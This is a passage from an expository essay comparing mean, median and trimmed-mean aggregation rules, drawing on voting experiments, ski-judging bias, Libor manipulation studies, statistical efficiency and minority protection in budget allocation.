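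The French training tax works much like a mean. Firms must pay it but can choose which schools or training programmes receive the money, so each school's share is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much they pay. Renault and Trannoy observe that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. The theory predicts this, but a firm might also do it because it cares about only one school or wants to save paperwork.

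### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments can separate exaggeration from strong preferences, because the experimenters assign each player's peak and pay more when the result is closer to it. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran such an experiment, in which a group set the quantity of a public good at the mean of its members' votes. Later accounts of the results differ. Renault and Trannoy describe the misreporting as not very strong, with results between the honest and equilibrium predictions. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite the same experiment as evidence that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to find.

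De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested an easy case. Groups of 21 students in Milan received positions on a line from 0 to 20 and chose a number on the same line, 25 times. In one version, each position went to one student, and the result was the mean of the chosen numbers. Students below 10 should then report 0, students above 10 should report 20, and the student at 10 should report 10.

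The honest and equilibrium reports are the same at positions 0, 10 and 20. At the other positions, 44.4 per cent of the reports were exactly the predicted extreme and 8.9 per cent were honest. Students learned to exaggerate. Only about a quarter of the reports were at the predicted extreme in the first five rounds, when students saw no results. In a version where students didn't know how the others' positions were distributed, the share rose from 30 to 51 per cent during the first five rounds with feedback. Results moved towards 10, which is also the average position, so someone who saw only the results could have thought these groups were honest.

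Students near the ends of the line exaggerated most. Those within three places of an end chose the predicted extreme 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those within two places of the centre. Students near the centre may have exaggerated less because they already expected a result close to their position and had little to gain.

Another 84 students played with the median. Honesty was now the safe choice, but only 19.6 per cent of the reports were honest, and the share did not grow with experience. More than 70 per cent of the reports were either honest or at least on the same side of the previous result as the student's own position. A dishonest report of this kind usually does no harm under the median. If the median is 10, for example, a student at 4 who reports 0 has the same effect as one who reports 4. These students therefore had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

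Puppe and Rollmann found a similar pattern with 120 participants in Karlsruhe, who divided 100 units among three public projects in groups of five. Half of the groups used the mean for each project, and the others used the median, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. For each set of peaks, participants played five rounds knowing only their own peak and then three rounds knowing everybody's.

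| Honest reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 8.9% | 19.6% |
| Puppe and Rollmann | 6.2% | 19.0% |

Under the mean rule, 36 per cent of the reports in Karlsruhe exactly matched the main equilibrium strategy, which usually meant putting all the money into one project. When participants knew only their own peaks, honest reports fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth.

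Under the median, 60 per cent of the reports were best responses if everyone else was honest. Most of these participants had several best responses, and many chose a dishonest one. Some wrote that they had tried to irritate the others.

Puppe and Rollmann looked separately at the player in each group whose peak was the predicted result. These players had the most reason to choose carefully, but they were honest only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the others. When they knew everyone's peaks, they were honest 42 per cent of the time. In two of the four sets of peaks, the scaling made it profitable for this player to misreport, but nobody found the right misreport.

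The median groups still earned 18 per cent more on average than the mean groups, although the main equilibrium gave the same division of the money under both rules. When participants knew all the peaks, 89 per cent of the median groups' results were efficient, compared with 65 per cent of the mean groups'. A result is efficient if no other division would have helped one player without hurting another. The median groups probably did better because many mistaken reports leave a median unchanged, while every one moves a mean.

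### A vote over real money in Karlsruhe

Students voting on real projects behaved differently. In July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students to divide donations between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden (*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, 2022). They formed 30 groups of 17, gave each group €100 to allocate, and told half of the groups that the mean of their votes would set the split and the other half that the median would. Participation was voluntary, and 140 students voted.

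| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted | 74 | 66 |
| Said they had voted untruthfully | 5 | 6 |
| Average amount for the workshop | €64.97 | €70.47 |

If students had exaggerated under the mean, their votes should have been more spread out than under the median. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference in the spread of the votes or in any other feature they tested. A few students did exaggerate under the mean. One wanted the workshop to get €85, expected it to get €51, and voted for €100.

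The students' true preferences are unknown, and some may not have admitted to voting strategically. About a fifth of the voters gave one project everything or all but €1, which could have been exaggeration or an honest preference. But if students had exaggerated only under the mean, votes there should have been more extreme, unless the two groups happened to have different preferences that hid the effect.

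The students had no chance to learn from earlier rounds, and they received no payment that depended on the result. In Milan, too, exaggeration was much less common before students had seen any results. A lack of influence is a less convincing explanation, because about five students voted in each mean group on average, so one student could move up to €20 of the €100 from one project to the other. Even with the nine or so voters the students expected in their group, each could have moved about €11.

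## Does discarding the extreme reports solve the problem?

A trimmed mean seems to combine the strengths of both rules, because it uses more of the reports than a median does and drops the extreme ones that can distort a mean. Figure skating and ski jumping panels use trimmed means, often the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores. The administrator of Euribor, a benchmark interest rate for the euro, takes a trimmed mean of rates submitted by banks. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites a 2013 report by an international body of securities regulators, which recommended trimming because it weakens each panel member's incentive to manipulate the result.

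A player can still gain by sending an extreme report that the group discards. The group drops a fixed number of reports from each end, so when an extreme report takes one of those places, the group counts another report that it would otherwise have dropped.

### One judge on a panel of six

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow, and each judge scores the run from 0 to 100. On a results sheet reproduced by Krumer and colleagues, six judges gave one run 42, 53, 56, 58, 60 and 60. The panel dropped the 42 and one of the 60s, and the mean of the other four was 56.75.

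Suppose the judge who gave 56 had wanted to help the skier and given 100. The panel would have dropped the 100 and therefore kept both 60s. The scores that counted would have been 53, 58, 60 and 60, with a mean of 57.75. The judge would have raised the result by one point even though the 100 was dropped.

The judge who gave 42 could have raised the trimmed mean further, because a high score from that judge would also have made 53 the lowest score, causing it to be discarded.

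| Rule | That judge gives 42 | That judge gives 61 | That judge gives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.8 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| Mean after dropping one from each end | 56.75 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Median | 57 | 59 | 59 |

With trimming, a score of 61 does as much as a score of 100. In general, if a group of *n* drops *w* reports from each end, and the player with the lowest report switches to the highest, the result rises by

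(x₍n−w+1₎ − x₍w+1₎) / (n − 2w),

where x₍i₎ is the *i*th lowest of the original reports and *w* is at least 1. The new report doesn't appear in the formula. The gain depends on how far apart the other players are, so one player can't move the result without limit, but can usually move it a little.

### Why players still go to the extremes

Louis and colleagues worked out what happens when everyone tries this. In one of their examples, five players have peaks at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they all report honestly, dropping the lowest and highest reports leaves a mean of 0.35.

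The player at 0.05 wants a lower result but can't get one alone, because the group already drops that report. Reporting 0 would have lowered a plain mean, so the usual argument for trimming holds for this player. But the player at 0.15 can report 0, which brings the 0.05 into the calculation and lowers the result to 0.32. The player at 0.25 has the same reason to report 0. Once both report 0, the 0.05 counts, so the player who sent it also gains by switching to 0. The two players with high peaks report 1 for similar reasons. The group then drops one 0 and one 1, and the result is 0.33.

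| Rule | Honest result | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| One dropped from each end | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

The median has other equilibria with the same result, including the one in which everyone is honest. If fewer reports are discarded than under the median, players exaggerate as they do under the plain mean. Everyone reports one end of the scale or the other, except perhaps a player whose peak is exactly the result.

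These predictions use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by changing their reports together. The ordinary kind doesn't rule out any outcome when the group discards the extreme reports, because it is an equilibrium for all the players to report the same number, whatever that number is. The same is true under the median.

The result under a trimmed mean is again the median of the peaks and some phantom reports. The *k*th phantom is

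(k − w) / (n − 2w),

or the nearest end of the scale if this is below 0 or above 1. It is simply the trimmed mean when *k* players report 1 and the others report 0. For five players, the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the plain mean, and at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 when the group drops one report from each end. More trimming spreads the phantoms away from the middle of the scale, which leaves more of the decision to the peaks. The equilibrium result therefore moves towards the median peak and away from the middle of the scale, or stays where it is.

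With honest reports, trimming can move the result in either direction. Louis and colleagues give an example with peaks at 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 0.33 under the mean, 0.22 with one report dropped from each end, and 0.30 under the median. In equilibrium, the results are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, respectively.

Applying the formula to the nine players from earlier, with peaks from 18 to 32, shows one way in which trimming does help.

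| Reports dropped from each end | Equilibrium result, scale 0 to 100 | Equilibrium result, scale 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 32 |
| 1 | 26 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 (the median) | 24 | 24 |

On the wider scale, the player at 32 gets exactly what they want under the plain mean. Dropping one report from each end removes most of this advantage. But in every row except the last, eight of the nine players still report one end of the scale.

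### Three rules in a Cyprus laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested the theory with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of 80 rounds, a computer put the students into new groups of five and gave each member a different position from 1 to 100. The group then chose a number on the same scale, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and their position. A third of the students used the plain mean, a third dropped the highest and lowest votes, and a third used the median.

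Everyone could see all five positions. They could watch the others' votes on screen and change their own until the round closed, at an unpredictable moment between 20 and 25 seconds in. The table shows the average distance of the results from four benchmarks.

| Distance of the result from | Mean | One dropped from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median peak | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Middle of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
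| Equilibrium prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Honest result | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |

As predicted, more trimming moved the results closer to the median peak and further from the middle of the scale. Where the equilibrium and honest predictions differed, the results resembled a weighted average of the two, with 77 per cent of the weight on the equilibrium prediction. Louis and colleagues chose sets of positions for which the rules should give different results, so the differences between the rules would probably be smaller in a random sample of groups.

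Dropping one vote from each end made little difference to honesty. Votes were on average 20.3 points from the student's position under the mean, 19.5 with this trimming (not a statistically significant difference), and 12.5 under the median. Students with the lowest or highest position in their group did exaggerate less with trimming: 16.8 points, compared with 18.7 under the mean. This fits the example above, in which the player at 0.05 at first had no reason to exaggerate. Students whose positions ranked second or fourth in their group showed no such improvement.

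The live display made it easy to find a profitable exaggeration, so votes might be more honest in a secret ballot.

In the published version of this work, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) add that trimming raises the players' average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off player. The five peaks from the first example show both effects.

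| Rule | Equilibrium result | Average distance from a player's peak | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| One dropped from each end | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The average distance falls as the result approaches the median peak, where it is smallest. But each step also moves the result further from the player at 0.85, so a committee that cares most about its least satisfied member might do better not to trim at all.

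### Ski judges before and after trimming

Freeski halfpipe panels changed their scoring rule in the 2018/19 season, which allowed Krumer and colleagues to study whether trimming affects the scores experts give. Before the change, a run's result was the plain mean of five judges' scores. Afterwards, panels had six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores.

The data cover 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games from 2012/13 to 2023/24. Krumer and colleagues compared scores from judges of the skier's own country with the other judges' scores for the same run, adjusting for how strict each judge was that season. Judges gave their compatriots an extra 0.365 points before the change and 0.125 points after it.

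That is a fall of two thirds, but it is not statistically significant in the pooled data. The estimated change is −0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are compatible with a change between a fall of almost 0.6 points and a rise of about 0.1. They don't establish that the bias fell, even though it was clearly above zero before the change and not clearly above zero afterwards.

The bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points in men's finals but hardly changed in women's finals, where it went from 0.477 to 0.468. Men's finals were the only one of ten overlapping subgroups of runs in which the change was significant at the 5 per cent level, and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

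Krumer and colleagues also counted how often the compatriot's score was the highest on the panel, splitting ties at random. An unbiased judge would give the highest score 20 per cent of the time on a panel of five and 16.7 per cent on a panel of six.

| Compatriot gave the highest score | Five judges, no trimming | Six judges, with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without bias | 20.0% | 16.7% |
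| Men's competitions | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| Women's competitions | 27.9% | 21.2% |

After the change, the men's figure was no longer significantly above the unbiased share, but the women's figure still was.

The larger panel makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Krumer and colleagues measure bias as the gap between the compatriot's score and the average of the others, and a sixth judge who agrees with the compatriot narrows that gap even if nobody changes their behaviour. They calculate that this could reduce the bias by at most 20 per cent, much less than the 66 per cent they measured. But 20 per cent of 0.365 is 0.073 points, well within the margin of error around the measured fall.

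Other changes could also have contributed, such as the automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores that officials began using around the 2019/20 season. The data include no panels that continued without trimming over the same years, so they can't show what would have happened to the bias without it.

### Judges with a reputation to protect

Trimming could make judges more honest even though it had little effect on the students in Cyprus. The students had conflicting positions and no correct answer to find. They were anonymous, and their pay depended only on the result, so they lost nothing by having a vote discarded.

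Halfpipe judges are supposed to agree on how good a run was. The official results sheet strikes out the dropped scores, and anyone can look up which judge gave them. The ski federation appoints judges before each season, so a reputation for bias could damage a judge's career. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges who want to appear unbiased will try to keep their scores among those that count. A single dropped score can't be very embarrassing, since a panel of six drops two on every run, but a judge whose high scores for compatriots are repeatedly dropped may attract attention.

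The chain of exaggeration in the five-player example also depends on players wanting to move the result in opposite directions. A halfpipe panel has at most one judge from the skier's own country. The other judges may have no reason to mark the skier down, and if they score honestly, the judge from the skier's country has no extreme low scores to offset.

Trimming also reduces what a biased judge can gain, even one who doesn't care about reputation. On the old panels, each extra point a judge gave added a fifth of a point to the result, but on the new ones, points above the other judges' highest score add nothing. The data are not enough to separate this effect from judges' fear of having their scores visibly discarded.

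### How far could a few banks move Libor?

Banks that submit rates for a benchmark can gain or lose large sums depending on the result. Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Each day a panel of banks submitted rates. The administrator dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter, then averaged the rest. For Euribor, the administrator drops about 15 per cent from each end.

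Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, illustrate the flaw in discarding the extreme reports with the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012. Seven banks submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent. Without the highest and lowest, the mean was 4.004 per cent. If the bank at 3.90 had submitted 4.03 instead, that mean would have been 4.012 per cent, an increase of 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The same change would have raised the plain mean by 1.9 basis points and the median by 1.0.

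These small amounts mattered because contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars referred to such benchmarks. Eisl and colleagues note that Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could make or lose €68 million for each basis point.

They repeated the exercise for three-month rates on almost 1,900 days from January 2005 to June 2012. For each day, they replaced the lowest one, two or three submissions with copies of the highest and recalculated the benchmark under several rules. The table shows the benchmark's average increase, in basis points, when one bank misreports and when three do.

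| Benchmark | Banks misreporting | Plain mean | Actual trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor (7 or 8 banks) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Australian dollar Libor (7 or 8 banks) | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar Libor (16 or more banks) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| US dollar Libor (16 or more banks) | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor (37 or more banks) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
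| Euribor (37 or more banks) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

A single bank could move all three benchmarks despite the trimming. The median would have been harder to move in every case except when three banks colluded in the small Australian panel. Three banks are close to half of that panel, and the median moves quickly as the share of outliers approaches one half.

This exception depends on the assumption that the colluding banks go no higher than the highest real submission. If they went higher, they could push the plain mean up without limit. They could do the same to the trimmed mean on the Australian panel. The administrator there dropped only one or two submissions from each end, so at least one of the three false ones would still count. The median could not rise above the highest honest submission. The simulation therefore makes the plain mean look safer than it is, and does the same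 for the trimmed mean on the smallest panel.

The banks' power to move the rate also grew during the financial crisis. Three colluding banks could have moved the US dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 basis points from then on. Borrowing costs had begun to differ more between banks, so their submissions were more spread out. A trimmed mean is easier to manipulate when the other players disagree more, as the formula for the judges' panel shows.

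Eisl and colleagues also tried choosing one of the submissions left after trimming at random each day. This hardly changed the average effect of manipulation but made the effect less predictable.

All of these calculations hold the other banks' submissions fixed. They measure what a few banks could have done, not whether any bank did it on a particular day. Most banks on the two Libor panels were inside the counted range only about half the time and often switched between too high and too low to be counted, so a discarded submission was poor evidence of cheating. But Eisl and colleagues cite Connan Snider and Thomas Youle, who found that submissions clustered near the cut-off points for trimming. A bank that wants to move the rate has no reason to go past those points, since a more extreme submission would only look more suspicious.

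### When the whole panel leans the same way

Publicity may have encouraged honesty among ski judges, but it gave the Libor banks a reason to misreport. The administrator published each bank's submission under its name, so a high rate signaled to the market that lenders considered the bank risky. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, used the US dollar submissions to separate banks' wish to look safe from their wish to profit on contracts tied to Libor.

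Bonaldi estimates that on every day studied from September 2007 to December 2010, the published rate was lower than honest submissions would have produced. The gap averaged more than 20 basis points in the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Most of it came from banks trying to look creditworthy. The profit motive accounted for less than 6 basis points in either direction for most banks in those months.

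The main estimate assumes that all the panel banks had the same average borrowing costs. Two other measures of those costs give the estimate some support, because Bonaldi's figure was between them on 85 per cent of days from June 2008.

Trimming is little help when most of the panel has the same reason to mislead. If every bank submits a rate 20 basis points too low, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median all fall by 20 basis points. By contrast, three colluding banks could have moved the US dollar rate by only 1.5 basis points on average. In 2013 the administrator began delaying publication of individual submissions by three months, which weakened the banks' reason to mislead.

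Stricter trimming may not help when banks' biases differ. In the model in *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design*, stricter trimming makes the gap between the published rate and the true rate more variable, and whether it helps overall depends heavily on how the biases are distributed. The paper supports proposals to audit the banks' actual borrowing costs.

Since then, benchmark administrators have relied less on what banks choose to report. Most Libor rates based on bank panels ended after 2021, and the remaining US dollar ones after June 2023, according to ICAEW's *Interbank rates*. Euribor is still a trimmed mean that drops 15 per cent of submissions from each end, but euribor.eu's *Euribor Data Source* puts the panel at only about 20 banks, roughly half its size in 2012. Other things being equal, each bank now has more influence than in the calculations by Eisl and colleagues. But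 banks must base their submissions on real transactions where possible, using a prescribed formula, as EMMI's *Euribor Transparency Indicators* (2026) explains.

The New York Fed uses medians for two of its overnight rates, the effective federal funds rate and the overnight bank funding rate. It weights each transaction by its size, so half of the money is lent at or below the published rate. A bank that wanted to move either rate would have to actually borrow or lend enough money at unusual rates to shift the median.

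## When is the mean the better choice?

The median gives up some precision in exchange for its protection against outliers, and a group without outliers gets nothing in return. Suppose *n* players independently estimate the same true value, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. In a large group, the variance (the average squared error) of each rule is

mean: σ²/n

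median: 1/(4nf²) = (π/2) × σ²/n,

where *f* is the height of the players' bell curve at its centre. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) covers the median's formula.

Since π/2 is about 1.57, the median needs 57 per cent more players to match the mean's precision. Statisticians usually express this as the inverse, 2/π, and say the median is 64 per cent efficient. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) describes the other 36 per cent of the data as squandered. If 100 players have a standard deviation of 10, their mean is typically off by 1.0 and their median by 1.25. The loss is slightly smaller in small groups, and with nine players the median is 67 per cent efficient.

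When there are no outliers, the distances that the median ignores are useful evidence about where the centre is.

### How many outliers justify the median?

A few unreliable players are enough to cancel the mean's advantage. In an example that goes back to John Tukey, everyone aims at the same true value, but a share *s* of the players have errors with three times the usual spread. Taking the usual standard deviation as 1, the variance of a single number is

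(1 − s) + 9s = 1 + 8s,

so the mean's variance is (1 + 8*s*)/*n*. The unreliable players' bell curve is three times as wide and therefore a third as tall, so the height of the combined curve at its centre falls by a factor of 1 − 2*s*/3. The median's variance is then (π/2)/(1 − 2*s*/3)², divided by *n*. The two rules tie when

1 + 8s = (π/2) / (1 − 2s/3)².

Both sides equal 1.80 when *s* = 0.10, so the median is more precise if more than about a tenth of the players are unreliable in this way.

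Compromises between the mean and the median lose less efficiency than the median does. Two examples are the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator. Huber's estimator uses squared distances for numbers near the candidate figure and plain distances for those beyond a threshold, so a number's pull stops growing once it passes the threshold. A very high threshold gives the mean, and a threshold close to zero gives the median. Huber's estimator is one of the M-estimators, which choose the figure that minimises a total penalty for distance. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives the median's low efficiency as the reason to consider M-estimators.

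The table shows how many players each rule needs to be as precise as the mean of 100 players without outliers. The trimmed mean drops a tenth of the numbers from each end, and Huber's threshold is 1.345 standard deviations.

| Outlier share | Mean | Trimmed mean | Huber's estimator | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 106 | 105 | 157 |
| 5% | 140 | 117 | 117 | 168 |
| 10% | 180 | 130 | 130 | 180 |
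| 20% | 260 | 163 | 160 | 209 |

When the mean and median tie, both compromises are much better than either. The figures for Huber's estimator assume the group knows the usual spread.

The outliers in this table are as likely to be too low as too high, so their errors partly cancel. If they are all too high or all too low, the mean loses its advantage sooner, especially in a large group. Suppose 5 per cent of the players give numbers three standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. In a group of 20, the mean still has the smaller typical error, about 0.27 standard deviations compared with 0.29 for the median. In a group of 400, the mean's error is 0.16 and the median's is 0.09.

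The median is hard to improve on when nobody knows where the outliers will be. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), if someone can shift a share *s* of the numbers arbitrarily, and *s* is below one fifth, the median's squared error is at most a constant times

σ²(1/n + s²).

Other rules can reduce the constant, but none can make the worst-case error shrink faster. The 57 per cent penalty mainly affects the first term, which becomes negligible as the group grows, while the second remains.

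### Does a growing group converge on the truth?

Dietrich and List prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for the median. They call a person competent if that person has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. If everyone is competent, has the same probabilities of error, and judges independently, the median's chance of being exactly right never falls as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty.

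For example, suppose each visitor to a fair guesses an animal's weight to the nearest pound, with a 45 per cent chance of guessing too low, a 45 per cent chance of guessing too high and a 10 per cent chance of being right. The median of nine guesses is exactly right 24 per cent of the time, the median of 101 about 69 per cent, and the median of 1,001 more than 99 per cent. In a large group, it is likely that fewer than half of the guesses are too low and fewer than half are too high. When that happens, the middle guess must be correct.

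Both chances can exceed one half only if people sometimes give the exact value. The theorem therefore suits grades or whole pounds better than a continuous scale, where nobody is ever exactly right.

The theorem depends on how many people err in each direction, not on how far. If the low guesses at the fair are 10 pounds too low and the high ones 40 pounds too high, the median still converges on the true weight, but the mean ends up 13.5 pounds too high. The mean does better when the errors cancel out in total but more people err in one direction than the other. If 60 per cent of people guess 20 pounds too low and 40 per cent guess 30 pounds too high, the mean converges on the true weight and the median ends up 20 pounds too low. Galton's ox contest was a mild case of this in the other direction, since the low guesses strayed furthest.

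Dietrich and List call their theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic". The assumption of equal competence matters least, because members of a large group need only be competent on average. Independence is a bigger problem, because people talk to each other and rely on the same evidence, which can mislead most of them in the same direction.

Their second theorem allows for this by treating shared evidence as part of the situation that people are judging. People now need only a *tendency* to be competent. For example, situations in which they have a 60 per cent chance of not overestimating must be at least as likely as situations in which they have a 40 per cent chance, and the same must hold for every other pair of chances that adds up to 100 per cent. Larger groups still do better, but there is a limit to their accuracy. If the evidence misleads most people in one case out of five, the median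 of even a huge group will be wrong about that often.

A bias that everyone shares harms the mean and the median equally, as the Libor example showed. Dietrich and List mention a possible remedy, using a fixed place in the sorted list other than the middle. Suppose 65 per cent of guesses are too low, 10 per cent are right and 25 per cent are too high. In a large group, the guess 70 per cent of the way up the list is then almost certain to be right. But the group needs to know about the bias in advance to choose that place.

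When people have separate pieces of evidence, the best estimate can be higher or lower than all of their individual estimates. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe two independent tests for a genetic trait that 1 per cent of newborns have. Of the newborns who test positive on the first test, 70 per cent have the trait, compared with 20 per cent of those who test positive on the second. The mean and the median of these figures are both 45 per cent, but a newborn who tests positive on both tests has a 98.3 per cent chance of having the trait.

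The calculation uses the odds of having the trait, which are 1 to 99 before any test. A positive first test multiplies them by 231, to 70 to 30. A positive second test alone would multiply them by 24.75, to 20 to 80. Together the two tests raise the odds to 231 × 24.75/99, or about 58 to 1. Most people in Piccione and Rubinstein's surveys instead used simple rules such as averaging. A group that combines separate evidence with such rules will go wrong whether it uses the mean or the median.

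### When a few large cases make up most of the total

The mean is the better choice when a group wants to know a total. Multiplying the mean by the number of values always gives the total, however uneven the values are, while doing the same with the median can give a figure far from it.

Suppose a hospital treats ten patients. Nine cost €1,000 each and one costs €91,000, for a total of €100,000. The mean cost is €10,000, which gives the right total when multiplied by ten. The median is €1,000, so a budget based on it would cover a tenth of the total. Dropping the highest and lowest costs before taking the mean also gives €1,000, because it leaves out the €91,000 treatment that the hospital still has to pay for.

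Healthcare costs often follow this pattern, with many modest bills and a few very large ones. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* notes that medical statisticians traditionally used rank-based methods for such data, but that health economists widely accept that policy makers need the mean. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a study of treatments for ectopic pregnancy, gives the same reason for using the mean: only the mean links the cost per patient to the overall budget.

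The median can still help a patient who wants to know what treatment usually costs, so *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability* recommends reporting both the mean and the median. *Direct Public-Payer Costs of Dialysis Therapies in Greece*, a July 2026 study, summarises patients' costs mainly with medians, then estimates national spending by multiplying both the mean and the median costs by the number of patients. The estimate based on medians is what Greece would spend if every patient on a given treatment cost as much as the middle one, rather than what it actually spends.

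The mean's sensitivity is still a problem in small samples. The mean cost of the hospital's next ten patients will be €1,000 if none of them is as expensive, and €19,000 if two are. The median would be €1,000 either way, but its stability wouldn't help the hospital set a budget.

An extreme cost may also be a typing error. Neither rule distinguishes an error from a real bill, so someone has to check. Leaving out the €91,000 makes the estimate worse if it is real, but if the correct figure is €910, keeping it makes the mean about ten times too high.

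### What a minority gets

Many groups have to settle a disagreement rather than estimate a true value or total. Renault and Trannoy give the example of a community that divides public money between Arabic and Hebrew schools, where each person cares about only one kind. Suppose that 60 of 100 taxpayers want all the money to go to one kind and 40 want it all to go to the other. The median gives the minority's schools nothing, although the minority pays taxes too, while the mean gives them 40 per cent.

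Whether the mean or the median is better overall depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) restates the standard result that the median maximises total welfare when each person's dissatisfaction equals the distance between the outcome and their preferred point. The table compares the mean and the median for the 100 taxpayers.

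| Rule | Minority schools' share | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0% | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Mean | 40% | 4,800 | 240,000 |

The median gives the lower total distance from people's preferred results, but 40 people bear all of it. If being twice as far from your preferred result is more than twice as bad, the mean can be better even for a group that cares only about total harm.

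The usual objection to the mean is also weaker in the schools example, because the two sides already want opposite ends of the scale and so can't exaggerate. The community could also get the same 40 per cent from the strategyproof rule described earlier, which uses phantom reports at equal steps, so protecting a minority doesn't always require a rule that players can manipulate.

Some tax systems work this way. Renault and Trannoy report that households in Ontario and Saskatchewan can choose whether their property taxes go to the public school board or a separate one. They cite an argument that this arrangement has limited conflict over the Catholic minority. As with the French training tax, those who pay more have more influence, so the system protects a poor minority less than it would if every household had equal influence.

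The mean does not help every minority. Suppose nine people decide what percentage of a fund to spend on a service. Four want 10, two want 70 and three want 90, so the median is 70. If they use the mean and everyone exaggerates, the first four report 0 and the other five report 100, which gives 55.6. The three people who want 90 would do better under the median. Renault and Trannoy show that switching to the mean is sure to help a minority on the high side if its share of the weight is greater than the median. Here the minority's share is 33 per cent, which is below the median of 70 per cent. In the schools example, the share is 40 per cent and the median is zero, so the condition is met.

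In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2024) compared several rules for dividing money or time and found that the average had the best fairness properties. For example, if each voter wants everything to go to one project, the average divides the money in proportion to how many supporters each project has. The average isn't strategyproof, but Elkind and colleagues argue that this matters less when voters can't easily predict each other's preferences, as at a large conference dividing its time between talks and social events. The Milan experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because students there learned to exaggerate even without knowing how the others' positions were distributed.

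### Strong and weak preferences

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a voting method in which voters grade every candidate and the one with the highest median grade wins. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a page on a website that campaigns for using averages instead, reproduces a 1998 example by Rob Lanphier in which 99 voters give scores from 0 to 100.

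| Voters | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 |
| **Mean of all 99** | **74.25** | **26.25** |
| **Median of all 99** | **50** | **51** |

B wins by one point, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A by at least 48 points. The remaining voter's scores are the medians for both A and B, so that voter decides the election. If that voter had given A a 52, A would have won.

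A smaller example on the same page seems less contrived. Three friends score two pizzas from 0 to 9. Two give pepperoni 9 and mushroom 8, while the third, who can't eat pepperoni, gives pepperoni 0 and mushroom 9. Pepperoni has the higher median (9 against 8), but mushroom has the higher mean (8.3 against 6) and is probably what most groups of friends would order.

Defenders of the median reply that a rule that counts strength of feeling gives voters a reason to exaggerate it. Balinski told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2009 that averaging scores was a "ridiculous method" because strategic voters can manipulate it. In the pizza example, if everyone gives their favourite 9 and the other pizza 0, the means are 6 for pepperoni and 3 for mushroom. Averaging protects the third friend only if the other two honestly report how little they mind. In Lanphier's example, by contrast, A would win easily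 even if everyone exaggerated.

The website responds that in large elections where voters score the candidates, many don't push all their scores to the extremes. It also points out that the median protects less against exaggeration in elections, because the protection covers voters who want each candidate to get the right score, and most voters care more about who wins. Suppose the medians are 6 for one candidate and 5 for another, and a voter's honest scores are 3 and 4. This voter prefers the second candidate and may be able to raise that candidate's median by giving a 9 instead of a 4.

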